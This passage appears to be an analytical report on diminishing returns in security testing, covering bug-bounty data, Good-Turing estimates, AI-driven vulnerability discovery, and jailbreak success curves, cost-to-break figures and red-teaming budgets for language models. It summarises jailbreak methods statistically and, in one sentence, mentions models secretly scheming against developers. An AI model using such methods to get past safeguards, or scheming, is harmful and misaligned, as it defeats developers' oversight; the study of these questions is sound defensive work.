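
Under the first formula, of every 100 hunters who find one flaw in a programme, about 28 find a second and one or two find a tenth. Later finds bring higher rewards, but not high enough to make up for the lower chance of making them. Under the second, a programme with twice as many hunters has about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each hunter has particular skills and soon runs out of flaws those skills can reveal. They advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping those who have done well.

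This fits Brady and his co-authors' observation about new testers, but the data don't prove that an hour of a new hunter's work is more productive than an hour of an existing hunter's. Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours hunters worked. A hunter who found two flaws and stopped may have run out of ideas or found a programme that paid better. Popular products may also attract many hunters and have many flaws, in which case recruiting more people for a small product wouldn't bring the same increase in flaws found.

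The fall over time has a similar problem. According to the third formula, a programme receives about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many after a year. Twitter was an exception, with an almost constant rate of finds. But in one of the researchers' statistical models, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one, so some of the decline probably came from hunters leaving for new targets. A developer that sees reports fall needs to know how many people are still looking before it concludes that few flaws remain.

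### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a quick measure of how flat a discovery curve has become. Suppose a developer has 200 reports, sorts them by kind of flaw, and sees that 30 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next report shows a new kind is

U ≈ (kinds seen once) / (number of reports) = 30 / 200 = 15%

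This works because any of the 200 reports, had it arrived last, would have been new only if no other report showed the same kind of flaw. That is true of 30 reports, so if the next report resembles the earlier ones, its chance of being new should be about 30 in 200, or 15%.

The estimate can help a developer decide whether to continue. If each report costs $500 to obtain and check, the next new kind will cost about $500 / 0.15, or $3,300. The cost rises as repeat reports leave fewer kinds that have appeared only once. The 15% is the chance that the next report reveals a new kind, not the share of kinds still undiscovered. There could be three common kinds left or thousands of very rare ones.

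*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapted this and related methods from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme reasons that the rare things a search has found are evidence about the still rarer things it hasn't. He tested several estimates on six programs that he fuzzed for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly little bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs.

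*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when testers have found no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. Testers can count each path an input takes through the program as a kind of behaviour. If a million inputs include 50 paths seen only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 1 in 20,000. If any remaining error would appear as a new path, the chance that the next input exposes one can't be higher than that.

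Such a bound may not be very reassuring, since a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second gets through 20,000 in 20 seconds. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants the chance to be below 1 in 100 million. The same fuzzer would run 100 million inputs in about 28 hours. His methods can estimate how much more testing that target would require.

Bounty reports can easily bias the estimate. A programme that pays only the first finder discourages duplicates, so nearly every kind of flaw appears once and the estimate comes out close to 100%, however few flaws are left. Fixing each flaw as soon as someone reports it has a similar effect. In a contest, one participant who submits the same trick fifty times lowers the estimate but reveals little about what others would find. A developer using the method should therefore keep duplicate reports, record who sent them and decide in advance what counts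 as a distinct kind of flaw.

### Does old software run out of flaws?

If bug hunting used up a program's flaws, reports about old code should become less frequent. Rescorla couldn't rule out that the rate stayed constant for years. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter re-examined the question using better data on when each flaw had entered the code. They studied 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began.

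Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In the researchers' model, the average gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42. The model implies that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the period. It was the only one of seven models to fit the data acceptably. In both this model and the theory of Brady and his co-authors, the total number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of time.

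The depletion was slow. Half of the original flaws reported during the study had survived for at least 2.6 years after the first release, and the decline in reports became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were searching or how skilled they were. If interest in OpenBSD had halved, reports could have halved even if the remaining flaws were no harder to find.

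In a follow-up, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. They conclude that both products became more secure with age, although newly written code was not necessarily safer than old code. Part of the apparent improvement may only reflect that people have had less time to find flaws in recent releases.

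Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, counted the changes programmers made to fix vulnerabilities in three other projects and found no sign that flaws were running out.

| Project | Vulnerability reports matched to fixes | Rate of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla (Firefox and related programs) | 292 | Peaked in 2007, then fell by 93% |
| Apache httpd, a web server | 66 | Peaked in 2005, roughly constant from 2007 |
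| Apache Tomcat, an application server | 21 | Rose until 2009 and again in 2011 |

Neuhaus and Plattner think Mozilla's fall probably happened because its programmers were moving their work to a code repository the study did not cover, so it is weaker evidence of depletion than it looks. Tomcat's rise is based on only 21 reports. The study therefore suggests that depletion wasn't obvious, but it is weaker evidence that depletion wasn't happening.

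The OpenBSD result and this one are compatible because Ozment and Schechter followed a fixed set of old flaws, while Neuhaus and Plattner included flaws in new code. For example, a program might start with 100 flaws, and each year hunters might find, and developers fix, a fifth of those remaining. Without new code, the yearly finds would be 20, 16 and then about 13. If programmers add 20 new flaws a year, the yearly finds stay at 20 even as the original flaws disappear.

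### How new code restarts the curve

Every large update gives hunters code that nobody has searched, including common flaws that testers would already have removed from older code. For this reason, Maillart and colleagues suggest that companies tell hunters about major updates and perhaps raise rewards temporarily.

The size of an update is a poor guide to how many flaws it brings. The release that followed OpenBSD's starting version added or changed about 420,000 lines, in which people had reported 14 vulnerabilities by the end of Ozment and Schechter's study. They had reported none in the new code of a later release that added or changed about 400,000 lines. The earlier release introduced important security components, which may have attracted more hunters. Across the eight releases old enough to compare, Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of new code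 and the number of flaws.

### How new tools restart it

A new tool can make bug hunting productive again without any change to the program, because how rare a flaw is depends on how people search for it. A fuzzer running 1,000 random inputs a second would need about 32 years, on average, to find a flaw that only one input in a trillion exposes. A tool that reads the code and works out where the programmer made a mistake might find the same flaw in a few hundred attempts.

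In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team gave many copies of the model a program's source code and asked each to look for a flaw, starting from a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same one.

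One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, present for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and the 20 years after it. It would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The roughly 1,000 runs it took to find the bug cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

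Their clearest example of an exhausted method is the fuzzing of FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. Researchers have fuzzed it so heavily that they have written whole papers on how to fuzz such libraries. The model found a flaw that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. But it shows that when fuzzers stop finding bugs in a program, the reason could be the limits of fuzzing rather than a lack of bugs.

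Anthropic chose to publicise these examples, so they don't show how often a new tool succeeds where old ones have failed. A broader comparison used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, which was also the source of most of Böhme and Falk's programs. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash in each run on a scale from 1 to 5. Two earlier Claude models each caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest grades and a handful in the next two, and it took full control of ten programs, the highest grade. Every model had the same number of runs, so more attempts can't explain the improvement, although the newer model may have used more computation in each run.

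A developer whose search has stopped finding new flaws can check whether few flaws remain or the method has reached its limit by giving a small part of the budget to someone who searches differently. If that person quickly finds serious flaws, the lack of new findings was poor evidence that few remained. If several quite different methods also find nothing, the developer has more reason for confidence, but only about flaws those methods can find.

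The new curve should flatten too, as AI tools run out of flaws that are easy for them to find. Nobody has published enough data to tell how soon. The duplicate reports that now reach Linux's maintainers every day could be an early sign of flattening, since under the Good-Turing estimate, more duplicates mean a lower chance that the next report is new.

Checking and repairing flaws currently takes longer than finding them. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. The confirmed share may be lower among the rest, because Anthropic sends the most severe candidates for review first. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes. An attacker with a similar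 model may be able to find the unfixed flaws with much less effort than earlier bug hunters would have needed.

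## Do attacks on AI models show diminishing returns?

Software researchers count flaws, but researchers who attack AI models mostly count how often their attacks succeed. The same test can produce both a success curve and a discovery curve. A success curve shows the chance that at least one attempt at a fixed forbidden request has worked after a given number of attempts. A discovery curve shows how many distinct kinds of failure testers have found after a given amount of effort.

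Two models can have the same success curve but very different discovery curves. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed against each of two models. In model A, every success exploits the same flaw. Model B has 100 flaws, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing any particular one. After 100 attempts, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success against either model. Repairing one flaw would stop all of these attacks on A but would lower B's success rate only from 1% to 0.99%. After 10,000 attempts, testers would expect to have found A's one flaw and about 63 of B's 100.

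Researchers have measured success curves many times. They have published almost no discovery curves for AI models.

### How the chance of success grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000, and 95% for 3,000. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can make a few thousand, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

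In this example, returns don't diminish for an attacker who hasn't succeeded yet, because each attempt has the same 0.1% chance of success. But real attackers don't know their chance of success, and a long run of failures suggests that they have picked a hard request. Across a set of requests, attackers succeed on the easy ones first, and then progress slows. The table shows three requests with a 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% chance of success per attempt.

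| Attempts at each request | Easy request | Middle request | Hard request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each hundredfold increase in attempts adds about 33 percentage points to the average. Common and rare bugs produce the same slowdown in software testing.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported a regular pattern in real success curves. The attack sends a model many random variations of the same request, and the results roughly followed a power law:

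−log(ASR) = a × N^−b

ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of requests that have succeeded at least once within N attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. If b were 0.3, halving that share would take about ten times as many attempts. Curves fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the results at 7,200 with errors of 6.3% for image inputs and 2.5% for audio, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the higher final success rates.

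### Polynomial or exponential growth?

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) explains when the share of unbroken requests falls as a power law in the number of attempts and when it falls faster. If P is the chance that a model answers a request safely, the chance that k answers are all safe is P^k. The share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is the average of P^k over all requests. As k grows, this average depends almost entirely on the requests that are hardest to break, because attackers have already broken the others.

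If some requests have P arbitrarily close to 1, the unbroken share falls polynomially, as C × k^−ν. If every request has at least some minimum chance of failure, the share falls as C × k^−ν × e^−μk, where e^−μ is the highest value P can approach. With ν = 0.5 and μ = 0.001, going from 1,000 to 10,000 answers cuts the unbroken share about threefold under the first formula and more than 25,000-fold under the second.

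In the experiments, small open models followed the polynomial pattern when attackers only repeated a request, and moved towards the exponential one when they added specially crafted text. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the polynomial pattern even under attack. If that holds generally, attackers with a good enough method can largely avoid diminishing returns on weak models but still face them on strong ones.

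Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a different explanation for the exponential phase. Every finite test set has a hardest request, and once attackers have broken all the others, the unbroken share falls exponentially, even if it would fall differently with a larger set. In the table above, this happens after about 10,000 attempts, when only the hard request is left. Biroli tested this explanation by drawing random subsets from a list of 400 harmful requests. The exponential phase began later in larger subsets, as we would expect if it came from the size of the test.

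Biroli also found no fixed power law, as the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. The share of requests that no attempt had broken therefore fell faster and faster. A developer who fits a power law to the first hundred attempts would tend to overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after 10,000.

Biroli's alternative model, fitted to 100 variations of each request, predicted the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2 for two small open AI models. A rival method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The result supports the theory, but the forecast used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts it covered.

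These curves also depend on which judge decides what counts as a success. On the same answers, one automated judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. Human checkers agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Biroli's model fitted the curves from both judges, but the height of such a curve may be a poor measure of real harm.

Short tests also leave open whether the unbroken requests are impossible or just rarely succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) stopped at 100 attempts per request, when its success curves were still rising. Some requests worked on nearly every attempt, others worked rarely, and a large share never worked. To extrapolate, the paper had to assume that some requests can never succeed. But a request with a 0.1% chance per attempt would fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 failures don't show that a request is impossible.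 The curve will soon level off if the unbroken requests are impossible, but if each has a 0.1% chance, attackers will break most of them within a few thousand attempts.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer might test 1,000 different prompts, see no failures, and then release the model to people who will send it millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, presents a way to estimate the failures that those millions of prompts will produce.

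Jones and colleagues start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that seems to fail may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Researchers can sometimes calculate this probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of prompts grows predictably with the size of the sample. Its logarithm shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

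For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6, and the best in 1,000 has 1 in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the best prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the best in 100,000 about 1 in 60. (The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after transforming each one to −log(−log p).)

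The researchers tested this method on prompts that a model had written to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability that any one of 90,000 prompts would succeed, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, some as small as 100, 72% were. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%, but such a forecast could still warn a developer about a failure that no tester has seen. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

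Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is much quicker to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Attackers who learn from each refusal violate that assumption, and they succeeded most often in Franco's attacks on Fable 5. A low forecast is therefore poor evidence of safety against a skilled attacker.

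Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to allocate a testing budget. One model wrote better attack prompts, but a cheaper one could write 10 to 100 times as many for the same money. Choosing between them based on the forecasts was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the highest probabilities reached by the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one case, they correctly indicated that the cheaper model was the better choice, even though the more expensive model's results improved faster with each extra prompt.

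### Counting queries and computation

He et al. compared 11 attack methods, allowing up to 100 queries per request, and found that their success rates levelled off for different reasons. The most efficient method succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average, using about four queries for each, so it had almost no requests left to try. A set of eight fixed templates stopped at 24% because it had run out of templates. A tester who sees a flat curve needs to know which of these has happened. In the second case, only a different method can show whether the other 76% of requests are safe.

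More complicated methods did not always work better. Random variation succeeded on 81.3% of requests on average, a higher rate than six of the seven methods that used a second model to write or refine attacks. The seventh, the most efficient method, saved queries to the target by making many calls to the attacking model, so counting only queries to the target understates the computation it needs.

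In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured all of an attack's work in arithmetic operations. They tested three kinds of attack on small open models. They plotted the share of requests on which an attack succeeded against the average computation per request, and recorded how much computation it needed to succeed on half of them.

An attack that uses the model's internal calculations took 20 times as much computation on the largest of three Qwen models as on the smallest. An attack that uses ready-made templates took only 2.8 times as much. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so much of the twentyfold increase probably comes from the extra computation needed for each step rather than from better resistance. The smaller increase matters more for safety, because an attacker can choose whichever working method needs the least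 computation.

The computation needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm within a single model. In another test, the researchers developed attacks on one model and used them on another. The success rate rose quickly to about 15%, and further computation on the first model didn't raise it. The test gives little evidence about what a different approach would have achieved.

Measuring effort by computation also leaves out work that others have already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that copying a ready-made jailbreak from the internet counts as zero computation. Similarly, AISI's testers needed only ten minutes for one model because an attack on it had already been published.

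### How FAR.AI calculates the cost to break

Timm and colleagues express effort in dollars. They tested each of their 1,000 random combinations of techniques in stages, to avoid paying for full tests of attacks that obviously didn't work. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones from that area. If it worked on at least half of those too, they tried it on the area's full set of 72, and that result decided whether it counted as universal in that area.

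The headline cost to break a model is the total spent on it divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The published figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 to find 63 on Grok 4.5 ($58 each) and about $5,000 to find 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro ($278 each). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

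The researchers also made a more detailed estimate for an attacker who stops at the first jailbreak they can confirm:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

For example, suppose a query costs 5 cents. The attacker makes 8 quick queries with each combination and another 95 with the 10% that look promising, which averages 17.5 queries, or about 88 cents, per combination. If one combination in 20 proves universal, the expected cost of finding one is about $17.50. Without the quick check, the attacker would make all 103 queries with every combination, and the expected cost would be $103. The last term raises the estimate if many of the working combinations share the same techniques. That correction is debatable, because an attacker drawing at random is just as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different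 ones. The similarity matters more after a repair, which might stop all ten similar jailbreaks.

| Estimate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spent per universal jailbreak | $58 | $278 | None found |
| Detailed estimate, areas other than biology | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | More than $14,200 |
| The same without the quick check | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | More than $14,200 |
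| Detailed estimate, biology | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, but the order of the areas changed. By the simple average, cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest area, at $24 per jailbreak. By the detailed estimate, cyber was the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok had any universal jailbreaks, at $206. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence about which model is weaker than about which safeguards a developer should repair first.

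The $14,200 figure is a statistical bound. It is roughly the cost of trying 333 combinations, the average number an attacker would need if 3 in 1,000 succeeded. The bound is the same for all four models even though their developers charge different prices per query, so it is best read as the limit of what the test could detect.

The $14,200 bound also applies only to random search with this kit. AISI's experts often needed just hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.6. If an expert costs $200 an hour, ten hours would cost $2,000. AISI worked under more favourable conditions than an ordinary attacker, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a skilled attacker might spend much less than $14,200. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, and its researchers expect such attacks to work better against the most robust models.

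### When the target is more capable than the attacker

The effort an attack takes also depends on who or what is attacking. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so they wouldn't refuse. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using four methods that imitate human testers.

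The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve as a function of the capability gap between attacker and target. Attackers well ahead of the target usually succeeded, and success dropped sharply once the target was ahead.

They measured the gap on a logit scale, log(s / (1 − s)), where s is the exam score. On this scale, moving from 80% to 90% counts about twice as much as moving from 50% to 60%. They treated a human red teamer as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8% and forecast that human red teamers would become steadily less effective as models improve.

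The results are strong evidence about pairs of models, but much weaker evidence for the forecast about people. An exam score is a crude measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking. Even among the models, success correlated more strongly with social-science scores than with science and mathematics scores. People's capability also isn't fixed, since they can use better models and tools when these appear, as AISI's testers do.

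Capability alone does not protect a model. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, and the researchers left them out when they fitted the curve for target models. AISI found a much weaker link between capability and resistance to attack, perhaps because it used different attacks and models. Both results are consistent with safety training making a substantial difference.

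If the capability gap does matter, an unchanged model becomes cheaper to break as attacking models improve. A developer that measured the cost of breaking its model as $14,000 at release would need to measure it again when a better attacker became available.

### What happens to the value of human hours?

On the weakest models, automation already costs less than people. FAR.AI's random search found a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 for $58, less than one hour of an expert's time would cost at $100. An expert is still worth paying if the developer wants many jailbreaks. FAR.AI's expert set, put together by one experienced red teamer, produced about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks per combination as random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several areas.

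On the strongest models, neither random search nor the expert's combinations of known techniques found anything. AISI's experts got further by inventing new attacks. Automation therefore seems to reduce the value of hours spent combining known techniques, while hours spent on new ideas stay as valuable or become more so.

Automation also reduces the time people spend on preparation. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that takes a goal in plain English, then chooses the attacks, runs them and reports the results. They say it cuts weeks of work to hours and leaves people to decide what to test. In their example, about 85% of attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded without anyone writing code. All three work for Dreadnode, which makes the tool. The 85% success rate also suggests an easy target, so the example provides little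 evidence about well-defended models.

Attacks that take little effort to run create more work for reviewers. FAR.AI's automated judges, when checked against human labels, wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of real successes. If one attempt in 1,000 really succeeds, 100,000 attempts would produce about 76 correct flags and 2,300 false ones at those error rates, so a reviewer would read about 30 false alarms for each success found. FAR.AI largely avoids this problem by counting only combinations that work on most of the requests in an area. A developer looking for narrow jailbreaks can't filter the results that way, so automating more of the attacks may require more hours of human checking.

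### How many kinds of failure are left to find?

Success curves can't answer this question because they start from a fixed list of requests. An attack that breaks all 200 requests on a list may exploit one weakness or fifty, and the result doesn't cover harms outside the list. Counting successes doesn't solve the problem either. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an early work on automated testing, reported tens of thousands of failures and found that some methods were good at producing varied test cases and others at producing difficult ones. A developer that chose a method by its success rate alone might therefore find fewer kinds of failure.

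FAR.AI's comparison comes closest to measuring whether more skilled effort finds new kinds of failure. Across ten combinations of model and area, the expert's attacks did best where random search had done best, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively but did not uncover new ones. However, the expert had to use the same kit of 67 techniques as the random search and spread the attacks evenly over its 23 main strategies. Someone free to invent techniques might have found something new, as AISI's testers have done.

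To draw a real discovery curve, a developer would need the same records as for the Good-Turing estimate, plus the time and effort behind each finding. Developers probably have much of this information already, but they have not always published it. Anthropic, for example, has not published when bounty hunters found each of the 13 high-risk jailbreaks in one version of its safeguards, or how many of the jailbreaks exploited the same weakness. A curve based on 13 findings would be rough, but one of the first for a leading AI model.

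## How much red teaming does a frontier model need before release?

Suppose testers attack a model for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If finds arrive at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance drops to 5% when r × T is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r ≈ 3 / T

If red teamers find no failures in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3 finds per 1,000 hours, and another 10,000 hours of equally skilled work could produce up to about 30 finds. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The 30 finds might also be the same jailbreak discovered by 30 people, in which case one repair could stop them all.

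However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak. If the rate is at the bound, attackers who spend A hours have a 1 − e^(−3A/T) chance of finding at least one. The table shows this chance after 1,000 hours of testing in which the red team found no jailbreaks.

| Hours attackers spend | Expected finds at the bound | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 95% |
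| 10,000 | 30 | Almost 100% |

To bring this worst-case chance down to 10%, testers need about 28 clean hours for every hour that attackers will spend. For 10,000 hours of attacks, that is about 285,000 hours of testing, or 140 people working full-time for a year. No developer has reported human testing close to that scale. A clean result is good evidence that jailbreaks aren't easy to find, but weak evidence that a large number of attackers won't find one.

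### Why the rate isn't constant

The bound applies only to attackers as skilled as the testers. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's combinations of techniques worked 12 to 26 times as often as random ones. If attackers find jailbreaks 20 times as fast as the testers do, 1,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak are equivalent to only 50 hours of the attackers' time. That result would still be consistent with attackers finding a jailbreak every 17 hours.

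The same total number of hours can also uncover different failures depending on how it is divided among people. A hundred people who each gave up after ten hours would add 1,000 hours to the total, but they would probably all miss a jailbreak that takes one person 27 hours to develop. That was the average time for the universal jailbreaks that hunters found in one version of Anthropic's safeguards.

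A new attack method can quickly make an old red-teaming result much less useful. In January 2026, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks in about 1,700 hours of attacks on its production safeguards, which implies a rate of at most roughly one every 580 hours. In February, according to CNAS, AISI developed a more powerful method for attacking models without access to their internals. The January bound was still correct for the attackers and methods in that test, but nobody could use it to predict how well the safeguards would resist the new method.

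The model may also change during testing, because developers often repair its safeguards. Hours spent testing an earlier version count only if the repairs didn't introduce new weaknesses. Even an unchanged model might behave differently in use than in testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that red teaming can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, meaning secretly working against its developer. Such a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that testers would never see one.

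### When should testers stop?

The simplest rule is to require a fixed number of hours of red teaming. A developer can record the hours in timesheets, and a regulator can check them. But the developer could use inexperienced testers or have them attack an older version of the model. Hours are also a very poor measure of effort for automated searches, which can run on one machine or a thousand.

A fixed target also needs a rule for what happens after a find. Suppose the target is 1,000 hours and testers find a universal jailbreak in hour 990. If the earlier hours still count, the developer can release the repaired model after only ten hours of testing, when the bound is still about one find every three hours. If the count restarts, the developer can eventually pass by luck. With a true rate of one find per 500 hours, a 1,000-hour run has about a 14% chance of finding nothing. A developer whose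 repairs achieved nothing would still get a clean run after an average of about 3,200 hours of testing. Readers therefore need to know about the failed runs as well as the clean one.

A developer could also set a threshold for the expert time or money needed to break a model. For example, it might release the model only if a skilled team needs more than 40 hours, or an attacker more than $50,000, to find a universal jailbreak. To apply this rule, the developer has to specify the attacker's skill, tools and access, what counts as universal, and which harms to test. The unnamed model that Davies and his colleagues tested would have passed a one-hour threshold on biology but failed it on other harms.

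Luck can also affect the result. If a team takes 10 hours on average to find a failure, and failures turn up at random, it has a 14% chance of taking more than 20 hours. A developer that hired three such teams and published only the slowest result would have a 35% chance of reporting more than 20 hours. The developer could also train the model to resist the particular attacks used in the test.

FAR.AI treats its own tests as a minimum. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards covers attacks that other developers' defences already stop, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet it. Failing such a standard is informative, but passing it doesn't show that a model is secure.

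A developer could instead stop testing when the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report shows a new kind of failure falls to, say, 2%. The developer would need to record every report, including duplicates, and sort them into kinds by fixed rules. Without fixed rules, the developer in the earlier example of 200 reports could merge similar kinds until only four appeared once, which would lower the estimate from 15% to 2% without any more testing.

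This rule works well for narrow failures, which testers find in large numbers. It is of little use for universal jailbreaks in a strong model, because testers may not find any to count. It also ignores severity, so a new way to make a model swear counts as much as a new way to get help with a weapon.

In principle, testing should stop when another hour costs more than the harm it prevents. The harm prevented is roughly

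chance of a find × chance that attackers would have found and used the same flaw × harm they would have done

Suppose the chance of finding a flaw in hour t of testing is 1/t, so that finds become rarer over time, as in Brady et al.'s software theory. Suppose also that attackers would have used one flaw in five, and that an hour of testing costs $300. Testing is then worth its cost until t reaches 0.2 × harm / $300. That is about 6,700 hours if each exploited flaw would cause $10 million of harm, and about 670,000 hours if it would cause $1 billion. These figures are invented, but under these assumptions the worthwhile testing time is proportional to the estimated harm, so a developer that underestimates harm tenfold will test for a tenth as long as it should.

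Nobody knows these numbers well, so this rule is easy to manipulate. The developer pays for the testing and loses sales while it waits, but other people would suffer most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop too early, and it can justify the decision with an optimistic guess about any of the numbers.

No single rule is enough to decide a release. Comparing cost and harm is the right way to decide how much to spend, even with rough numbers. A low chance of finding new kinds of failure is a better reason to bring in different testers than to release the model.

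### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $400,000 to spend on testing one model. The developer gives each failure points based on how serious it is, then estimates how many points' worth of failures each additional $100,000 of testing would find. The figures in this example are invented.

| Spending | Experts paid for their time | Bounty | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
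| Second $100,000 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Third $100,000 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

The developer gets the most from spending $200,000 on experts, $100,000 on a bounty and $100,000 on a competition, for a total of 150 points. Spending all $400,000 on experts would bring 112 points, because experts find less with their third and fourth $100,000 than any other group finds with its first.

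This assumes that the three groups find different failures. If the experts would also find three-quarters of what the competition finds, the competition adds only 10 points. The developer would then do better to spend the competition's $100,000 on more experts or a larger bounty, either of which would add 20 points.

The result also depends on how the developer scores failures. The competition's 40 points might come from 40 narrow failures worth one point each. If the developer cared only about universal jailbreaks, it would have no reason to hold the competition.

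A developer that offers a bounty keeps any prize money nobody wins and can leave the offer open after release, but it still has to pay people to review the reports.

The developer also has to decide whether the experts should test first. If they do, and it fixes what they find, it won't pay bounties for the same flaws. If everyone starts at once, testing finishes sooner, and the overlap between the groups' findings gives a rough idea of how much each has missed.

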